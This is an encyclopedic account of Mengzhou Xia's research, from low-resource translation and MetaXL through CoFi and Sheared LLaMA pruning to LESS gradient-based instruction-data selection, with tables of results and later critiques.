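# Mengzhou Xia: research and career from Fudan and Carnegie Mellon to Princeton, OpenAI and a faculty appointment

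## Fudan, Carnegie Mellon and languages with little data (to 2021)

Mengzhou Xia is a machine-learning researcher who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. She writes on her homepage that she aims to develop algorithms that train capable models with less computing power. She completed her PhD at Princeton in 2025 and then joined OpenAI. She is due to become an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where she earned her master's degree.

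Xia's first degree, from Fudan University in Shanghai, was in data science and software engineering. An older page from her Princeton years names Graham Neubig, who co-wrote most of the work described below, as her adviser at Carnegie Mellon. Danqi Chen supervised her doctorate. *Pre-training and Aligning Language Models* (Xia, 2024) lists three internships during the PhD, and Chen's page *Current Members* lists Xia's job at OpenAI and her upcoming one at Carnegie Mellon.

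| When | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| – | Bachelor's degree in data science and software engineering | Fudan University |
| 2019 and 2020 (dates of her papers from there) | Master's student under Graham Neubig | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2019 or earlier | Intern | Tencent AI Lab |
| By 2021 | Doctoral student under Danqi Chen | Princeton University |
| During the doctorate | Intern | Microsoft Research, Meta AI, Bloomberg AI |
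| 2025 | PhD in computer science | Princeton University |
| After the PhD | Member of technical staff | OpenAI |
| Listed in September 2026 | Incoming assistant professor, Machine Learning Department | Carnegie Mellon University |

### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions or follow instructions. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it has learned. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns from very large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is absent from Xia's early papers but has a large role in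 her later work.

The gradient of a training example is the direction of parameter change that increases the model's error on that example fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Learning from one example helps with another if their gradients point the same way, and undoes some of what the model learned from the other if they point in opposite directions. Xia used this in 2021 to transfer knowledge between languages, and in 2024 to choose training data.

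### Translation by way of a related language (2019)

The oldest entries in Xia's *Publications* are four papers from 2019, all about translation or transfer between languages. She wrote one of them, *Graph Based Translation Memory for Neural Machine Translation* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2019), as an intern at the AI Lab of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Professional translators look up similar sentences that have already been translated, and the paper's system automates this. It searches its training data for such sentences, keeps only their translations and merges them into a graph, so that a word several of them share appears only once. The translation network uses this graph when it translates a new sentence. On European Union legislation in English, French, Spanish and German, the system beat a standard network without the memory, and it needed less time and space than an earlier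 method that stored every word separately.

Legislation suits that approach because it is repetitive and plentiful. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, lack both advantages. Xia, Kong and colleagues studied four of them in *Generalized Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Translation* (2019): Azerbaijani, Belarusian, Galician and Slovak. Their collection of translated TED talks had 208,000 Russian sentences with English versions but only 4,500 Belarusian ones. They aimed to turn the Russian sentences into text close enough to Belarusian to train on.

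When translated text is scarce, researchers usually turn to back-translation. They train a system to translate from English into the low-resource language, run plenty of ordinary English through it, and use the output as extra training data. But this reverse system is trained on the same few thousand sentences, so its output is poor. Translating through a related language splits the job into two easier steps. Xia and colleagues give the example of the Azerbaijani word *düşüncələrim*, "my thoughts". It is hard to match with English because it corresponds to two English words, but the Turkish word, *düşüncelerim*, differs only in having *e* in place of each *ə*.

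Their method first builds a dictionary between the two related languages without a human lexicographer. For each language separately, a program represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. It then finds the rotation that best aligns one language's embeddings with the other's. Given matched embeddings $X$ and $Y$, this is the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|WX - Y\|^2$, subject to $W^\top W = I$, which preserves distances. The starting matches are words that both languages spell identically. After the rotation, a pair of words enters the dictionary only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. A looser rule that gave every word its closest match added many more words but produced worse translations for every language except Belarusian.

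The program then replaces every word in the sentences of the language with more data that appears in the dictionary, and leaves the others unchanged. One of the paper's examples converts Portuguese to Galician. The Portuguese for "to wait in the hands of a series of very professional strangers" is *esperar nas mãos de uma série de estranhos muito profissionais*. Substitution turns this into *esperar nas mans de unha serie de estraños moito profesionais*. Most of the words are now Galician, but the grammar is still that of a word-for-word translation.

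A second network refines the result by unsupervised translation, which needs no translated sentence pairs. It trains on real and imitation Galician text through two tasks. In one, it restores sentences whose words have been dropped or shuffled. In the other, it translates a sentence from one style into the other and then recovers the original from its own output. After training, it produces *esperar nas mans dunha serie de estraños moi profesionais*, contracting *de unha* to *dunha* and shortening *moito* to *moi*, as a Galician writer would. The human Galician version uses *agardar* for "wait" and is otherwise the same from that word on.

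Finally, the researchers train a translation system on the real sentence pairs from both languages, then fine-tune it on a mixture of real and converted pairs. The English half of each converted pair is the human-written text originally paired with the Portuguese, so any conversion errors are in the system's input, not in the English it learns to produce.

The paper scores the systems with BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, with most translation experiments scoring between 1 and 40. The best results came from applying word substitution to both the existing sentence pairs of the related language and English Wikipedia sentences that a machine had first translated into that language.

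| Language (relative) | Sentence pairs with English | Base model | Back-translation from English | Word substitution, two sources | Same, with refined sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani (Turkish) | 5,900 | 11.83 | 11.84 | 15.74 | 15.91 |
| Belarusian (Russian) | 4,500 | 16.34 | 15.72 | 24.51 | 23.69 |
| Galician (Portuguese) | 10,000 | 29.51 | 29.19 | 33.16 | 32.55 |
| Slovak (Czech) | 61,000 | 28.12 | 29.79 | 32.07 | 31.58 |

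The base model had already trained on the related language's unconverted sentences, so the gains of 3.6 to 8.2 points come from converting them. Back-translation lowered the scores for Belarusian and Galician and clearly helped only Slovak, which had by far the most data. Belarusian, which had the least data, gained the most from substitution.

Refinement brought the Portuguese sentence much closer to real Galician, raising its BLEU score from 0.18 to 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 1, but systems trained on the refined sentences translated only about as well as systems trained on the crude ones. When the researchers added refined sentences to their best recipe, the score for Azerbaijani rose by 0.2 points and the scores for the other three languages fell. They think this is because refinement starts from the substituted text and so inherits the dictionary's mistakes. Substitution seems to work largely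 by making rare words less rare. Methods that lifted more words out of the bottom tenth by frequency tended to get higher BLEU scores. The whole approach needs a closely related language with plenty of translated text, and many languages have no such relative.

### Predicting a score without running the experiment (2020)

Four languages is also a small sample, and readers interested in another language have to guess the results for it. Testing every method on every language takes too much computation, so researchers tend to pick a few languages out of habit. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program could estimate the missing scores from those already published.

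Their predictor, NLPerf, predicted an experiment's score from a description of the experiment. The description covered how far apart the languages were in geography, ancestry, grammar and sounds, along with features of the data such as the number of training sentences, their average length, the size of the vocabulary and how many words two collections of text shared. Where several models had attempted the same task, the description also included a label for the model, but nothing about how it worked inside. NLPerf used gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree of yes-or-no questions corrects the errors of the trees before it.

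Three of the nine tasks were forms of translation. The others were compiling bilingual dictionaries, linking names to database entries, tagging parts of speech, analysing word forms and two kinds of grammatical parsing. For each task, the researchers hid a fifth of the past results, trained the predictor on the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. The predictor did better than simple averages on all nine tasks.

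For one task, translating TED talks from 54 languages into English, they also asked ten specialists who had each published at least three papers on machine translation to guess the BLEU scores. Accuracy was measured by root mean square error, a typical miss in BLEU points that gives large misses extra weight. The specialists' error was 9.38 when they guessed from the descriptions alone and 7.29 once they could see the same training records as the predictor. The predictor's error was 6.04, and only one of the ten specialists came close to it.

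It beat the experts, but nobody did well at the task. An error of six points is larger than the gain from Xia's 2019 method in three of its four languages. On a different collection, with 995 past results to learn from compared with 54 for the TED task, the error was 2.50, accurate enough to be much more useful.

The predictor was much less reliable outside the range of its training records. Xia and colleagues tried it on two language pairs it had not seen, cutting the training data to various sizes and predicting the score at each. The error was 1.83 for Turkish to English and 9.97 for Portuguese to English. The Portuguese error was larger because Portuguese scores high even with modest amounts of data, and the records held only two other results at that level. A trial on Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile and Argentina, also failed, because its sentences were far shorter than any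 in the records. Xia and colleagues still counted extrapolation over dataset size among the successes in the paper's conclusion, which is generous given one good result and one bad one. The weakness also matters because the tool was meant to spare people experiments on neglected languages, which are the most likely to differ from the records.

The more lasting use may be in choosing which languages to test. The researchers searched for small sets of languages whose results best predicted all the rest, and found that good sets mixed language families and dataset sizes. They then tried the five pairs that papers on bilingual dictionaries most often report, all between English and German, Spanish or French. A predictor trained on those five pairs had an error of 43.44, almost as high as with the worst set the search found, on a task where accuracy ranged from near 0 to 78.

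### MetaXL (2021)

By 2021 Xia had moved to Princeton, but she did most of the work on *MetaXL* (Xia, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) as an intern at Microsoft Research. Neubig was again a co-author. *MetaXL* returned to the problem of borrowing from languages with more data, this time using XLM-R, a multilingual model pre-trained on text in 100 languages. The eight target languages, including Quechua, Maori, Turkmen and Guarani, were not among those 100. Each had 100 labelled examples for the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence.

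The obvious approach is joint training, which fine-tunes the model on those 100 examples together with 5,000 from a source language such as English. This helps, but a multilingual model's representations of sentences (the numbers it computes for them internally) tend to fall into different regions for different languages, such as English and Telugu, even when the task is the same. What the model learns in one region may not carry over to the other.

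In 2019 Xia had replaced the words of the source language. MetaXL leaves the words alone and reshapes the representations. It inserts a small extra network after one of the model's layers, and only source-language examples pass through it. Training alternates between two steps. First the main model, with parameters $\theta$, learns from a batch of source examples as the small network, with parameters $\phi$, has reshaped them:

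$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_s(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $L_s$ is the error on the source examples and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Then the updated model attempts a batch in the target language, and the small network changes in whatever way would have made that attempt go better:

$$\phi' = \phi - \beta \nabla_\phi L_t(\theta')$$

Substituting the first equation into the second shows what this amounts to:

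$$\nabla_\phi L_t(\theta') = -\alpha \nabla_\phi \left( \nabla_\theta L_s(\theta, \phi)^\top \nabla_\theta L_t(\theta') \right)$$

The term in brackets is the product of the gradients of the source and target examples, which is large when the two point the same way. Each update therefore alters the English representations so that training on English moves the model in the direction that training on Quechua would. After training, the researchers discard the small network.

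They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of real names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. They chose the related languages with LangRank, a tool Xia had helped develop at Carnegie Mellon for picking source languages.

| Training data | Joint training, average F1 | MetaXL, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 target-language examples only | 56.39 | – |
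| With 5,000 English examples | 69.06 | 71.13 |
| With 5,000 examples from a related language | 72.74 | 73.69 |

With English as the source language, MetaXL raised scores by an average of 2.07 points. Scores rose for six languages but fell by about three points each for Ilocano and Meadow Mari. The average gain came from the training procedure, because adding the same small network with ordinary training made the model worse than leaving it out.

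Ordinary joint training with a related source language beat MetaXL with English as the source. "Related" is used loosely here, since LangRank paired Quechua with Spanish, which belongs to a different language family. The score for Quechua still rose from 66.10 to 79.65. Min Dong, Ilocano and Meadow Mari, however, did better with English.

MetaXL added little when the source language was a good one. Its average advantage was then 0.95 points, and without Turkmen, which gained almost nine, the average would have dropped slightly. Scores fell for four of the other seven languages. The advantage also shrank with more English data, from 2.07 points with 5,000 examples to 1.05 with 20,000. When tested on French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, which the underlying model already handled well, MetaXL lowered the score for every language, by four points for French.

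These experiments also predate today's large multilingual models. In a spring 2025 guest lecture, *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*, Xia dated the start of chat models to 2022 and of reasoning models to 2024. The translation systems of 2019 were small networks trained from scratch, and XLM-R needed fine-tuning for each task, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model handles Galician or Quechua.

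## Princeton and smaller language models (2020–2023)

Xia's doctoral adviser was Danqi Chen, who co-leads Princeton's natural language processing group. In Chen's group, Xia shifted her research from transferring knowledge between languages to the cost of language models, especially how a university lab could produce a good small one.

Bloomberg and Apple helped fund Xia's work. She won a Bloomberg Data Science PhD Fellowship in 2022. The call for applications offered up to three years of funding for a student's own research proposal, with a 14-week internship at the company each summer. Xia interned at Bloomberg AI during her doctorate. In 2024 Apple chose her as one of 21 PhD scholars in AI and machine learning, which gave her funding, internship opportunities and an Apple researcher as a mentor.

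### CoFi (2022)

The two main ways to get a small, fast model from a large one were distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate the large "teacher", and pruning, which deletes parts of the large network. Deleting scattered individual parameters seldom makes a model faster, because ordinary chips process numbers in whole blocks. Structured pruning removes entire components instead, but by 2022 it had rarely made a model more than two or three times faster, while distillation could make one more than ten times faster.

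In *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022) closed most of that gap with CoFi (coarse- and fine-grained pruning). They applied it to BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of 12 heads that combine information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately through 3,072 intermediate units. Between layers, a list of 768 numbers, called the hidden dimensions, represents each word.

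CoFi attaches on/off switches, called masks, to components of every size. For the feed-forward part the calculation becomes

$$F(X) = z_{\text{part}} \left( g(XA) \odot \mathbf{z}_{\text{units}} \right) B$$

where $X$ is the input, $A$ and $B$ hold the parameters, $g$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Setting $z_{\text{part}}$ to 0 deletes the whole part, and setting one entry of $\mathbf{z}_{\text{units}}$ to 0 deletes one intermediate unit. Other masks cover the attention parts, the single heads and the hidden dimensions. A parameter survives only if every mask that covers it is on.

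The large switches help because training rarely turns off all 12 heads, which would also delete an attention part. When the researchers removed the layer switches, a model of the same size and accuracy ran 8.4 times faster than BERT, instead of 12.1 times.

Gradients cannot adjust a mask that is only ever 0 or 1, so during training each mask is a random number between 0 and 1 that usually lands at one end or the other, and training shifts the odds. A penalty pushes the sparsity, the share of parameters deleted, towards a chosen target of up to 95%. The shrinking model also learns by distillation to match the output probabilities and internal representations of the full model, the teacher. Because pruning removes layers during training, CoFi keeps re-pairing each chosen teacher layer with the most similar remaining one. On one task it settled on pairing the teacher's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12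 with the smaller model's layers 1, 2, 4 and 9.

The paper's main comparison is with TinyBERT₄, a distilled model. The scores here are for MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Parameters, without word embeddings | Speedup | MNLI accuracy | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 85 million | 1× | 84.8 | – |
| TinyBERT₄ | 4.7 million | 11.4× | 78.8 | about 350 |
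| CoFi | 4.4 million | 12.1× | 80.6 | at most 20 |

The comparison of training times slightly favors CoFi, because almost all of TinyBERT₄'s 350 hours go on a general stage that serves every later task, whereas CoFi starts again for each one. Even so, all nine tasks in the paper would take CoFi at most 180 GPU-hours, compared with 336 for TinyBERT₄'s general stage alone.

CoFi beat TinyBERT₄ on seven of the nine tasks. Xia and colleagues write that their smallest models keep more than 90% of the full model's accuracy on all the datasets, but in their own results the score on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, fell from 61.2 to 35.6.

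Each CoFi model could do only the task it was pruned for. The paper suggested pruning general-purpose models next, which might take less computation than distilling them.

### How models of different sizes learn

Xia also wrote two papers with researchers at Meta AI. *Prompting ELECTRA* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) used a model trained to tell original words from substitutes. Given a few examples, the model answers a question by scoring how likely each possible answer is to be an original word. On a wide range of tasks, this method beat models trained to fill in blanks.

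The other paper came out of her Meta internship. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, published at a conference in 2023, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) asked whether large models learn differently from small ones or just get further. They used OPT, a family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its developers supplied copies of six models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, saved at intervals during training. All six had trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

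The researchers tracked perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's size or training computation did. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt, small and large models with the same perplexity were about equally accurate. With equal training computation, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest.

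Some of these tasks had seemed to become possible suddenly at a certain model size. Followed through training, performance on them improved gradually.

The match between sizes was not perfect. The researchers generated text to which a small model assigns a higher probability than a large one does, by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for each next token from the 125-million-parameter model's. One result began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great", which is grammatical but makes little sense. Early in training, the probability of such text rose in models of every size. This trend later reversed in the larger models but never in the smallest. Xia and colleagues concluded that small models are already good at grammar and that scale mostly adds other kinds of knowledge.

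These results came from one family of models trained on one dataset, a limitation Xia and colleagues acknowledge. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) later examined over 1,400 saved copies of models with three architectures and two training sets, and found the same phases of learning in all of them. They measured word predictions, so their results support the shared order of learning more than the link between perplexity and task scores.

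### Sheared LLaMA (2023)

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models whose smallest member had 7 billion parameters. In her 2025 lecture, Xia described the problem as how to build a strong model with 3 billion. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) pruned LLaMA2-7B, the next version of Meta's smallest model, to that size and then trained it further.

CoFi could leave a different number of attention heads in each layer, and such irregular models run slowly. Sheared LLaMA fixes the final shape in advance, copying it from small models that other groups had designed.

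| Model | Layers | Hidden dimensions | Heads per layer | Intermediate units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 11,008 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 20 | 6,912 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 5,504 |

The masks work as in CoFi, but each kind of component has its own target in place of one overall sparsity. For the heads in a layer, the added penalty is

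$$\lambda \left( \sum z^{\text{head}} - H_T \right) + \phi \left( \sum z^{\text{head}} - H_T \right)^2$$

where $\sum z^{\text{head}}$ is the number of heads still switched on and $H_T$ is the target, 20 for the larger model. Training adjusts the parameters and masks to reduce the total error while adjusting $\lambda$ and $\phi$ to increase it. A mismatch therefore becomes more and more expensive until the layer has 20 heads. At 2.7 billion parameters, the regular shape generated 43 tokens a second against 37 for CoFi's irregular one. Its perplexity was slightly worse, 7.7 against 7.0, but about half a billion extra tokens of training made up the difference.

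Pruning used 0.4 billion tokens and damaged the model, which then needed 50 billion more tokens of ordinary pre-training to recover. The text came from RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data with seven domains, including web pages, books, Wikipedia and code. As it recovered, the model soon did better than expected on code from GitHub but lagged on C4, a large collection of web text.

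The researchers therefore changed the mixture during training, a technique they call dynamic batch loading. First they estimated the loss (prediction error) that a LLaMA2 model of the target size would have reached in each domain, by extending a curve fitted to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. At regular intervals they compared the pruned model's loss $\ell_t$ with this reference and updated each domain's share $w$ of the next batches:

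$$w_t[i] \propto w_{t-m}[i] \cdot \exp\left(\max(\ell_t[i] - \ell_{\text{ref}}[i],\, 0)\right)$$

A domain whose loss is 0.1 above its reference gains about 10% in weight before the shares are rescaled to add up to one. C4 makes up 15% of RedPajama but supplied 49.2% of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training data. The new mixture gave better test results than the original.

The next table shows average scores on 11 tests of common sense, reading and knowledge. The last column gives a rough estimate of training computation, calculated as parameters multiplied by tokens and scaled so that training the larger Sheared LLaMA on 50 billion tokens equals 1.

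| Model | Training tokens | Average score | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 50 billion | 51.0 | 0.5 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 50.0 | 24 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 50 billion | 56.7 | 1 |
| INCITE-Base-3B | 800 billion | 54.7 | 17 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 55.7 | 20 |
| LLaMA2-7B (the parent) | 2 trillion | 64.6 | 99 |

Both pruned models outscored others of their size by about a point, but they were much weaker than the original model. On MMLU, a four-option exam across many subjects, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 26.4, hardly better than guessing, while the original scored 46.6. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the pruned model solved 2.4% and the original 13.7%.

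Xia counted more than 800,000 downloads of the models in the year before her lecture.

### How much cheaper?

Xia and colleagues reported using 3% of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch, or one thirty-second. The full run used 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of OpenLLaMA's trillion, so its saving was about 20-fold. One thirty-second of a trillion is 31 billion, which suggests that the claim refers to the point partway through training where the pruned model matched OpenLLaMA. Based on the speeds in the paper, pruning added only about 60 GPU-hours to the roughly 2,900 used for the training that followed.

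Neither figure includes the computation used to train the parent model, LLaMA2-7B. By the table's estimate, that took about 99 times as much computation as training the pruned model on 50 billion tokens. Training both would take five times as much computation as training OpenLLaMA. Pruning would use less computation than training from scratch only if the same parent produced at least six small models.

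In the paper's appendix, Xia and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the pruned model with TinyLlama, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, more than LLaMA2-7B and the pruned model combined, and scored no better than the pruned model. They see this as strong evidence that pruning may be inherently more efficient. However, the comparison counts tokens, and training on each token takes about six times as much computation in a 7-billion-parameter model as in TinyLlama. Including the original training of LLaMA2-7B, pruning took about four times as much computation as training TinyLlama.

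A university group in 2023 could download the parent model for free, so pruning it did save compute. The claim is wrong only when it leaves out the condition that the parent was already available. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), about a pruned Polish model, gives the compute used for Sheared LLaMA as 3% "of the original pre-training compute", which a reader could easily take to mean the compute used to train the parent.

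Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Small LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned about half of it with each of several methods, and trained each pruned model on 50 billion more. The model pruned with Sheared LLaMA's method averaged 65.9% on eight tests. A model of the same shape trained from scratch averaged 58.4% with the same 50 billion tokens and 65.3% with all 250 billion. Pruning is therefore valuable when a trained larger model is already available, but has almost no benefit when that model must be trained first. Even matching the total number of tokens gives pruning an advantage, since by the same rough estimate it used about 60% more computation than training the small model from scratch.

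Xu and colleagues also found that the head start from pruning shrinks as more of the parent model is removed, and almost vanishes at 81%, about the share removed from LLaMA2-7B to make Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. But Xu's team used other pruning methods and a parent trained on a tenth as much text as LLaMA2-7B, so Xia's smaller model may have kept more of the head start.

### Later pruned models

Developers have kept the two stages, pruning followed by long training, but changed how each one works. The main change was to bring back distillation, which CoFi had used but Sheared LLaMA had left out because running the large teacher on all the training text takes a lot of computation. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA found distillation worth the extra computation and advised retraining a pruned model only this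 way. The model then learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the single token that came next in the text. A follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and produced two models of about half the size, one with narrower layers and one with 16 layers instead of 32.

The French company Mistral used a similar method for a product line. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company's engineers pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, retrained it by distillation, and repeated the process to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion. They pruned without learning masks. To choose layers, for example, they compared the size of the numbers entering and leaving each one, which takes much less computation. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports two rounds of pruning and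 distillation for a small Korean model, with a half-size model as an intermediate teacher.

Pruning still easily damages a model's reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's 16-layer model kept only 49% of its parent's score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test, even after distillation and further fine-tuning. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, by contrast, scored 67.6 on a harder mathematics test, compared with its parent's 55.8. It has 40 layers rather than 16, and the Ministral models were trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, at least 20 times as many as Xia's group had used.

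## Choosing training data, and harmless data that weakens safety (2024)

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning teaches it to do so by fine-tuning it on pairs of requests and good answers. By 2023 researchers had released large free collections of these pairs, but a model trained on all of them could be worse at a particular skill than one trained on a suitable subset.

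In February 2024, Xia and Sadhika Malladi, also at Princeton, published a method for finding that part. Two months later, Xia and another Princeton colleague, Luxi He, used a simplified version to find training examples that contain nothing harmful but weaken a model's safety training.

### How LESS works

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a developer has a few examples of the skill they want and a large pool of general instruction data. Xia and Malladi were equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

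LESS compares gradients, as MetaXL had done, but uses the comparison to choose examples. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate example $z$. Its loss $\ell$ on a target example $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$\ell(z'; \theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z'; \theta) \approx -\eta \, \langle \nabla \ell(z'; \theta), \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \rangle$$

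The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. A larger dot product means the loss on the target should fall more. Earlier researchers had used this estimate to find mislabelled training data.

It needs two changes to work for instruction tuning. One is to account for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Developers normally use Adam, which averages the gradient over recent steps and rescales it for each parameter, so the model does not move exactly along the gradient of the current example. LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with the update that Adam would make, written $\Gamma$.

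The other change corrects for answer length. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and this average tends to be smaller for long answers. Selecting examples by dot product therefore favours short answers regardless of content, and it produced markedly worse models. LESS instead uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradients and so measures only how closely their directions match.

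A model with two parameters shows the difference between ranking by dot product and ranking by cosine. If the target's gradient is (3, 4), a candidate with gradient (6, 8) points in the same direction, with a dot product of 50 and a cosine of 1. A candidate with gradient (20, 0) points in a rather different direction and has a cosine of only 0.6, but its dot product is 60 because its gradient is twice as long as the first candidate's. The second candidate therefore ranks higher by dot product but lower by cosine.

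The full score adds up the cosines at several points in training:

$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\left(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model after the $i$-th pass through a warm-up dataset, and $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average step size during that pass. The warm-up data is a random 5% of the pool, and the model goes through it four times. To save computation, the researchers use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, here less than 2% of the model's size. A random projection then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products. LESS ranks the candidates by their best score on any part of the target task and keeps the top 5%.

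Computing the gradients for the whole pool took 48 hours on one A100 data-centre chip. The developer can store them and then choose data for another task in less than a minute. According to *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024), a Princeton University blog post about the method, selecting data and training on it takes less time in total than training on the whole pool.

The warm-up was essential. When the researchers skipped it and took gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2 on their three tests, about the same as the 46.0 from random data. With the warm-up, the average was 49.3.

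### What 5% of the data could do

The pool held about 270,000 examples from four collections, none of which closely resembled the tests. The three tests were MMLU, the exam used for Sheared LLaMA; TyDiQA, in which the model answers questions in nine languages by finding the answer in a passage; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The last column of the table gives results for data selected using Llama-2-7B for a different model.

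| Model | Test | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS 5%, chosen with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 |
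| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons. The paper reports an advantage of 2 to 5 points, but the range was 0.6 to 3.7 when the same model was used to select the data and then trained on it. Training on the selected 5% beat training on the full pool in five of the nine comparisons, including all three for Mistral-7B but only one for Llama-2-7B.

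Data selected using Llama-2-7B worked about as well for the other two models as data selected using those models themselves. A developer can therefore use a small model to select data for training a larger one. In a separate experiment, data selected using a model with only 14 million parameters was useful for much larger models in the same family, even though the small model could not do the tasks itself.

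The researchers also looked at which examples LESS selected. For a Bengali question about a passage, two simpler methods selected other Bengali texts, one of them from a hate-speech dataset. LESS selected an example of the same task in English, a question about a passage on quantum computers. Training on such examples improved the Bengali answers.

### Later tests of LESS

One of those simpler methods, representation-based data selection (RDS), compares texts by a model's internal representations of them. It needs no gradients and takes much less compute, but it did worse than random selection in the *LESS* experiments. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, using an improved version called RDS+. It takes a weighted average of the representations of all tokens, while the original used only the last token's.

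When each method chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, training on the examples RDS+ chose gave an average score of 46.4 on seven tests, compared with 44.2 for LESS and 42.2 for the better of two kinds of random selection. Most of the gap between RDS+ and LESS came from one programming test, on which LESS scored 19.6 and RDS+ 31.8. LESS was five points ahead on TyDiQA. Ivison and colleagues thanked Xia for advice on running her code.

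Computation was the larger problem. With the full pool of 5.8 million examples, the average for RDS+ rose to 50.5, but LESS required too much computation for the team to run. For the same total computation, even RDS+ beat training on random data only when it selected roughly 326,000 examples or more. *LESS* had tested selections of about 13,500.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues at Harvard and MIT later examined the parts of LESS separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). They sorted a pool of examples into ten groups by similarity to the target examples and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with LESS's gradients, the more similar groups reliably gave lower loss on the target. There was no such consistent pattern when they measured it with RDS+ or a separate text-comparison model.

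However, lower loss did not always mean better answers. On four of five tasks, the group that the text-comparison model ranked most similar led to higher test scores than LESS's top group. Xia and colleagues had listed this gap between loss and accuracy among their method's limitations.

LESS's rule for picking examples fared worse than its gradients. It takes the candidates with the highest scores on any target, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that these cluster around only some of the targets. Taking the best remaining candidate for each target in turn worked better for small selections. For larger selections, the advantage over random data shrank, and with a newer pool of data, representations that take less compute matched or beat LESS on test scores.

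The scores may also become outdated during training. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes work in which one-step estimates predicted the actual drop in loss less accurately as training went on. The remedy was to select data again as the model changed, which would require more computation.

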